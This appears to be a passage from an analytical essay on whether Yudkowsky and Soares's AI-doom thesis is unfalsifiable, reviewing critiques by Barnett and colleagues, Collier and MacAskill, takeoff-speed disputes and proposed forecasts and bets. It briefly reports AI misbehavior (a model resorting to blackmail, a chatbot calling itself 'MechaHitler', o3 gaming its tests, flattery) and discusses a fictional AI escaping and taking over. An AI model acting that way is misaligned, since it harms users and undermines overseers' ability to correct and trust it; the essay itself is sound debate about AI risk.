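Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu made this charge most forcefully in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). Barnett also argued that GPT-4 was on a path to solving value specification. The three founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate human work, and the halt to AI development that Yudkowsky and Soares want would be very bad for its business. This conflict of interest is a good reason to check their claims, but it doesn't weaken their argument.

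They were responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Because the book's theory concerns what happens when developers train AI by methods like the current ones, the critics thought it should predict something about existing AI. They weren't demanding a hostile superintelligence as proof, but they argued that the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it predicts only what superintelligence will do.

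According to Barnett and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or predict that AI this good at language and reasoning would be so easy to make friendly. When this happened, they said that their theory had always been compatible with it. Barnett and colleagues left open whether the two had reinterpreted their old claims or whether the claims had always been vague enough to fit anything. Either way, the critics wrote, the theory explains data only after the fact.

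Yudkowsky and Soares say that a friendly chatbot is weak evidence of friendly motives, because its developers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues answered that people could raise the same doubt about anyone. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody takes the poisoning theory seriously without specific evidence. But nobody trained the coworker to bring cookies, so the comparison leaves out the reason Yudkowsky and Soares gave for discounting the chatbot's friendliness.

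The two sides also interpret the same misbehavior in opposite ways. An appendix to the book lists six kinds of incident as signs of "alien drives", including Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail and xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues replied that these are human failings, since Hitler was a person. But almost anything a model learns from human text will resemble something people do, so their "human drives" theory is also hard to refute. One reader suggested a possible counterexample, the fascination with spirals that appeared in several chatbots and has no obvious human equivalent.

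Barnett had made a shorter version of the complaint in a 2024 forum comment. Several people at MIRI seemed to put the chance of human extinction from AI this century above 80 percent unless the world paused development, while he put it below 20 percent. He wrote that MIRI's researchers rarely made novel predictions about what would happen before the end. He argued that anyone whose model supports such confidence should be able to derive some earlier predictions from it. Yudkowsky usually answers that endpoints are easier to predict than the path to them, which Barnett called a cop-out.

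Readers defended Yudkowsky's answer with examples. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly decay within an hour. Forecasters can describe the climate of 2100 without knowing the weather two months from now. A critic replied that forecasts for 2100 come with forecasts for 2040 and 2070, and that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky before impact.

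The atom example shows that endpoints can be easier to predict, but physicists know an atom's half-life because they have watched many similar atoms decay. Nobody has watched other civilizations build superintelligence, so confidence about this endpoint must come from an argument about how AI works. Barnett is right that such an argument would normally imply something about existing AI.

### Does the danger depend on an abrupt takeoff?

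Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can test their ideas only on AI that is too weak to kill everyone, and that those ideas then have to work the first time on AI that is strong enough to do so. Barnett and colleagues ask why anyone should expect such a sharp line between "before" and "after". They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off but too weak to take over the world. They expect AI to spend time in that middle range too, where people can observe and correct problems.

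Clara Collier, who worries about superintelligence herself, made a related criticism of the book in *More Was Possible* (2025), her review for the magazine *Asterisk*. She pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares give an abrupt takeoff two sentences in their introduction and never defend it. She thought their certainty depended on it anyway, because people would get more than one attempt at alignment if AI improved continuously, even fairly fast. Yudkowsky, responding to an earlier version of her essay, denied that his arguments needed a fast takeoff.

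Yudkowsky and Soares make the same denial in an appendix, with a story about enslaving young dragons that will one day be able to roast their owners. They say it makes little difference whether the dragons grow up quickly or slowly. Barnett and colleagues objected that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether a slow childhood would make them safer. They argued that experience with language models suggests time does help, because models became far more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 as OpenAI released them, saw problems and patched them. One reader answered that people couldn't patch an AI whose first failure killed them.

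In *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), a MIRI researcher gave a fuller reply. In the book's fictional scenario, the AI, Sable, can't improve itself much until it has taken control, because Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to show that the danger doesn't require an intelligence explosion. The researcher compared superintelligence to an asteroid that people detect late and get only one attempt to deflect, even though they have learned a lot from earlier spacecraft. On this view, research on current models is useful but insufficient, whereas Collier had described MIRI as calling it irrelevant.

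Collier accepted that she had overstated how much the book relied on a runaway loop of self-improvement. But she still thought the story needed a large jump, since Sable wakes up one night able to escape and carry out a plan to take over the world. A commenter replied that Sable only became better at solving problems, after three technical advances about as big as those between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Collier asked why, in that case, the lessons from earlier models wouldn't help people contain it.

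Collier's question is hard to answer if only abilities change. The better answer is that an AI's behavior could change suddenly even if its abilities had grown smoothly for decades. An AI that can't take over the world may have no use for plans to do so, and the first one that can may also be the first to make them. The MIRI researcher raised this possibility and called it a hard question, with people on both sides.

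The argument doesn't need an abrupt takeoff, but it does need an abrupt change of some kind to justify near-certainty. Without one, each generation of AI is good evidence about the next. Collier added that no particular level of intelligence is enough to take over the world, because success also depends on how people respond, including people working with other AI systems. That would make "before" and "after" even harder to distinguish.

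In the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill, who had reviewed the book critically, also questioned this confidence. He asked how anyone can be so sure that today's research, if it is merely insufficient, will still be insufficient after more years of work with help from AI of roughly human ability.

Arguing that the danger doesn't depend on the speed of takeoff protects the forecast of catastrophe from evidence of gradual progress, but not the forecast of an abrupt takeoff. Anyone who still expects a fast takeoff has to address that evidence separately.

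### Do the optimists have the same problem?

One defender of MIRI argued that falsifiability always concerns a pair of theories. If both predict the same observations for now, current evidence can't refute either of them. Many optimists also expect AI to keep improving, become more independent and eventually surpass people. They disagree with MIRI about what happens next, so the defender thought it was just as fair to call their claims untestable.

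The defender used the well-known cartoon of a dog sitting calmly in a burning room. Someone who says the fire will kill the dog also predicts that the room will get hotter. The room does get hotter, which is evidence against people who thought the fire would go out, but not against people who expected a bigger fire that would somehow spare the dog. The defender also complained that most people had at first denied both of MIRI's claims, that general AI was coming and that it would kill everyone, then later accepted the first and dismissed the second as unfalsifiable.

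This complaint has some merit. Suppose someone once thought general AI had a 20 percent chance of arriving this century and, if it arrived, a 50 percent chance of killing everyone. The combined chance was 10 percent. If language models raise the first figure to 80 percent, the combined chance rises to 40 percent. This person should be far more worried than before, and MIRI and everyone else who expected general AI early deserve some credit for the warning. But the evidence hasn't changed the 50 percent, which is the figure optimists dispute.

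Another participant doubted that falsifiability is symmetric. If Jesus returned tomorrow, that would refute the belief that he will never return, but no finite wait can refute the belief that he will. The defender answered that each day without a return is slight evidence against the belief that he will return, so a long enough wait would leave it with hardly any support. Christiano made the same point about Bob, who thinks the world could end at any moment up to a fixed date.

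The defender's answer works only if believers assign some probability to a return on each day. Proponents who expect fast takeoff at a threshold would likewise have to estimate how likely AI is to cross it in a given year, or at a given level of ability. Most have not. The two positions also stop being symmetrical whenever one side makes a prediction that the other doesn't. Barnett and colleagues predict that developers will keep fixing AI's faults as it gets stronger, which is riskier than saying nothing about the intermediate stage.

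### Untestable for now, or false?

A theory can be impossible to test today and still be true. One forum member pointed out that if nobody can test a claim, nobody can test its denial either, so untestability can't be evidence against both. Another thought the warning sign was high confidence in a claim that is hard to check, which fairly describes what bothers Collier and MacAskill.

Some readers of the essay by Barnett and colleagues thought it relied too heavily on experimental evidence. One argued that if certain risks follow logically from a future system, it is silly to object that nobody has observed them yet. For example, a person can already work out how an AI might pretend to share its trainers' goals. The reader added that when researchers do demonstrate such behavior, skeptics call the experiment artificial.

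Logic can show that a risk is possible, but it can show that the risk is near-certain only if the premises are near-certain too. Those premises are mostly claims about how training works, which people can investigate now. Barnett and colleagues disputed one of them. They argued that evolution could change only genes, whereas training adjusts every number in a network, so developers have much finer control over what an AI learns. A reader replied that the rule for making those adjustments is simple enough to fit into DNA, and that developers choose what to reward largely by instinct. People could find out whether either argument is wrong without building a superintelligence. The theory is therefore easier to test than the title *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* suggests.

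In a comment on *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, one defender agreed that Bostrom's 2014 book would have been more impressive if it had made bold predictions about the near future that came true. The commenter called the book "weakly unfalsifiable", but thought the same was true of nearly every book.

### Three different complaints

Critics use the word "unfalsifiable" for three faults that have different consequences. A theory may make no predictions about the present because it concerns only what happens later. Its supporters may have changed it to fit what happened. Or they may never have stated it precisely enough to test.

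A theory can reasonably make no predictions about chatbots, as long as its supporters don't treat chatbot behavior as evidence for or against it, whether a chatbot is friendly or praises Hitler. But Yudkowsky and Soares count bad behavior by current models as support for their theory, so they must count good behavior as evidence against it, at least slightly.

The two effects needn't be the same size. Suppose someone is 80 percent confident in the theory and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that next year's models will do something shocking. If that would raise their confidence to 89 percent, a year without a shock has to lower it to 79, because the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, must equal the original 80. One year without a shock changes their confidence very little, but ten would lower it noticeably. Barnett and colleagues would have a much weaker case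 if Yudkowsky and Soares had said roughly how large they think each effect is.

Changing a theory to fit new evidence is often just learning. It becomes a problem when people count the same evidence as support for the revised theory. Yudkowsky's 2008 theory may have other flaws, but evidence could count against it. Some of his older claims were clear enough for 1a3orn to score, and he has given up much of his confidence in small teams and modest hardware.

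Vagueness is the most damaging of the three faults. Suppose one theory gives an outcome a probability of 100%, while another gives equal probability to that outcome and three others. If the predicted outcome occurs, the odds of the first theory relative to the second rise fourfold. If one of the other three occurs, the first theory is refuted and the second is not. If a theory is too vague for anyone to assign probabilities to outcomes, no outcome can count for or against it.

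### Which explanations came before the evidence?

The table sorts the main explanations by these faults and gives the date when each was on record.

| Explanation | On record | What it has to explain | In place beforehand? | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A threshold | 2008 | Years of steady gains | Yes | Silent about the present; location never stated |
| The sharp left turn | June 2022 | Friendly, obedient chatbots | Yes for ChatGPT and later models | Silent about the present; trigger never stated |
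| LLMs as a different kind of AI | 2023 at the latest | Smooth improvement in LLMs | Partly: after GPT-3, before reasoning models | Partly changed after the fact |
| A return to danger through reinforcement learning | 2010s as a general fear, late 2024 for LLMs | GPT-4's good behavior | No | Changed after the fact |
| "Fast" as a year or two | 2008 as an aside, 2023 as Byrnes's definition | The absence of any jump within weeks | Mostly | Never stated precisely |
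| Danger at any speed | 2022 to 2025 | Gradual progress in general | Partly | Changed emphasis after the fact |

Of the reinterpretations, the threshold argument has the best claim to predate the progress it explains. Yudkowsky compared AI to Fermi's reactor twelve years before GPT-3, so he didn't invent the threshold to explain away chatbots. But he has never said where it is, so no amount of steady progress contradicts him.

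Soares also wrote down his prediction five months before ChatGPT was released, but he didn't say what level of ability would prove him wrong.

Byrnes's explanation is harder to date. In 2023, after GPT-3 and GPT-4 but before reasoning models and most of the revenue, he was already saying that some other kind of system would bring the discontinuity. He also admitted then that language models had surprised him, so his view of them was partly a revision. He has since stated his view more sharply than anyone else in the table has stated theirs.

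The argument from reinforcement learning has the most mixed record. People who feared reward-seeking AI in the 2010s were worried about the right training method, and Demski applied their worry to language models in 2024, before METR reported how often o3 gamed its tests. But he did so only after GPT-4 had behaved well and o1 had appeared. Proponents had not predicted that AI would first go through a long, mostly harmless stage of imitating people.

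The misbehavior of reasoning models also does not support MIRI's theory in particular, because researchers knew about this problem before MIRI existed. A commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues traced it back to a 1998 experiment in which a program learned to ride a simulated bicycle. Its designers rewarded it for moving toward a goal but forgot to penalize it for moving away, so it rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters.

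The history of the definitions shows that the looser meaning of "fast" came mostly from new people, so it reflects an imprecise word more than a changed theory. Separating danger from speed was a change of emphasis. Soares wrote in 2022 that an AI could take the sharp left turn without recursive self-improvement, but MIRI had made the intelligence explosion central to its case for years, and the 2025 book gave it a smaller role. Collier saw the same habit in Yudkowsky's argument about AI's values, where she thought the conclusion had stayed the same while the supporting facts changed. In 2006 he thought people would design AI by hand and still expected its values to change unpredictably. He now cites the fact that developers "grow" AI as a reason to expect strange values.

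That doesn't make the conclusion wrong, since different arguments can support the same conclusion, but it is a reason to check whether any fact about AI could have led Yudkowsky to a different one. He counted the rise of language models as a small update in favor of success, but he hasn't said what would cause a large one.

### What could still prove someone wrong

Byrnes has taken the clearest risk of being proven wrong by saying that LLMs will never become superintelligent. If one did, his main reason for ignoring their steady progress would be wrong. But he allows that an LLM that keeps learning by itself might turn into the kind of AI he fears, so he could say that a superintelligent system was no longer an LLM. For a fair test, somebody should decide in advance whether a system that began as a text predictor and later retrained itself still counts as one.

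His forecast that the new method will advance quickly is also falsifiable. If researchers found the method and spent a decade making it gradually more useful, he would be wrong about takeoff even if he had been right about LLMs.

Yudkowsky's guess that AI might go from mediocre to great at improving itself in about a month is just as definite about time, but less definite about the starting point. His critics could say that the month began long ago, since AI already writes code and runs experiments at the companies that build it. He could answer that AI isn't yet mediocre in the sense he meant, and nobody has agreed on a measure.

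The optimists have made some commitments too. MacAskill's best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, a single year will bring three to five years of progress at recent rates. He gives a 10 to 20 percent chance to much larger explosions. Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen about 14 points a year, so his guess implies a gain of roughly 42 to 70 points in that year. Ten years of progress in one year would be 140 points, so the companies could distinguish the two forecasts if the index still works at those levels.

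Barnett and colleagues predict that AI will pass through a middle range in which it sometimes resists control and people learn to correct it. They also wrote that the most plausible risks are those existing systems show, such as flattery and gaming tests. They would be wrong if models got harder to correct as they improved, or if a serious danger appeared that no earlier model had shown in a milder form. But they gave no dates or measurements, and they made much the same complaint about the book. Anthropic's 2026 case studies of misbehaving models don't refute them, because the harm was familiar. But the essay's remark that people rarely, if ever, catch AI plotting to kill everyone sets a very low standard.

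Christiano's forecast of a four-year doubling is the most precise prediction either side has made. A defender of fast takeoff offered two-to-one odds against it, but expected the details of the bet to be hard to work out because people who bet on disaster may not be able to collect.

In 2026, two readers of the Mechanize essay tried to solve the payment problem by having the skeptic pay $1,000 up front. If the world was still more or less normal at the end of 2034, the other person would repay $2,000, scaled up by the growth of a global stock fund over that time. Someone who spends the $1,000 at once comes out ahead on these terms if they think there is at least an even chance that money will no longer matter by then, either because everyone is dead or because everything is free.

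The skeptic estimated a 75 percent chance of getting the money back, which still made the bet about 50 percent better than owning the stocks. The other reader, whose median date for such changes was around 2035, liked the general structure but asked for a month or two to think about the numbers. Even if they had agreed, the bet would have tested only how soon AI transforms the world, since a gradual transformation by 2033 would have paid out the same as a sudden one.
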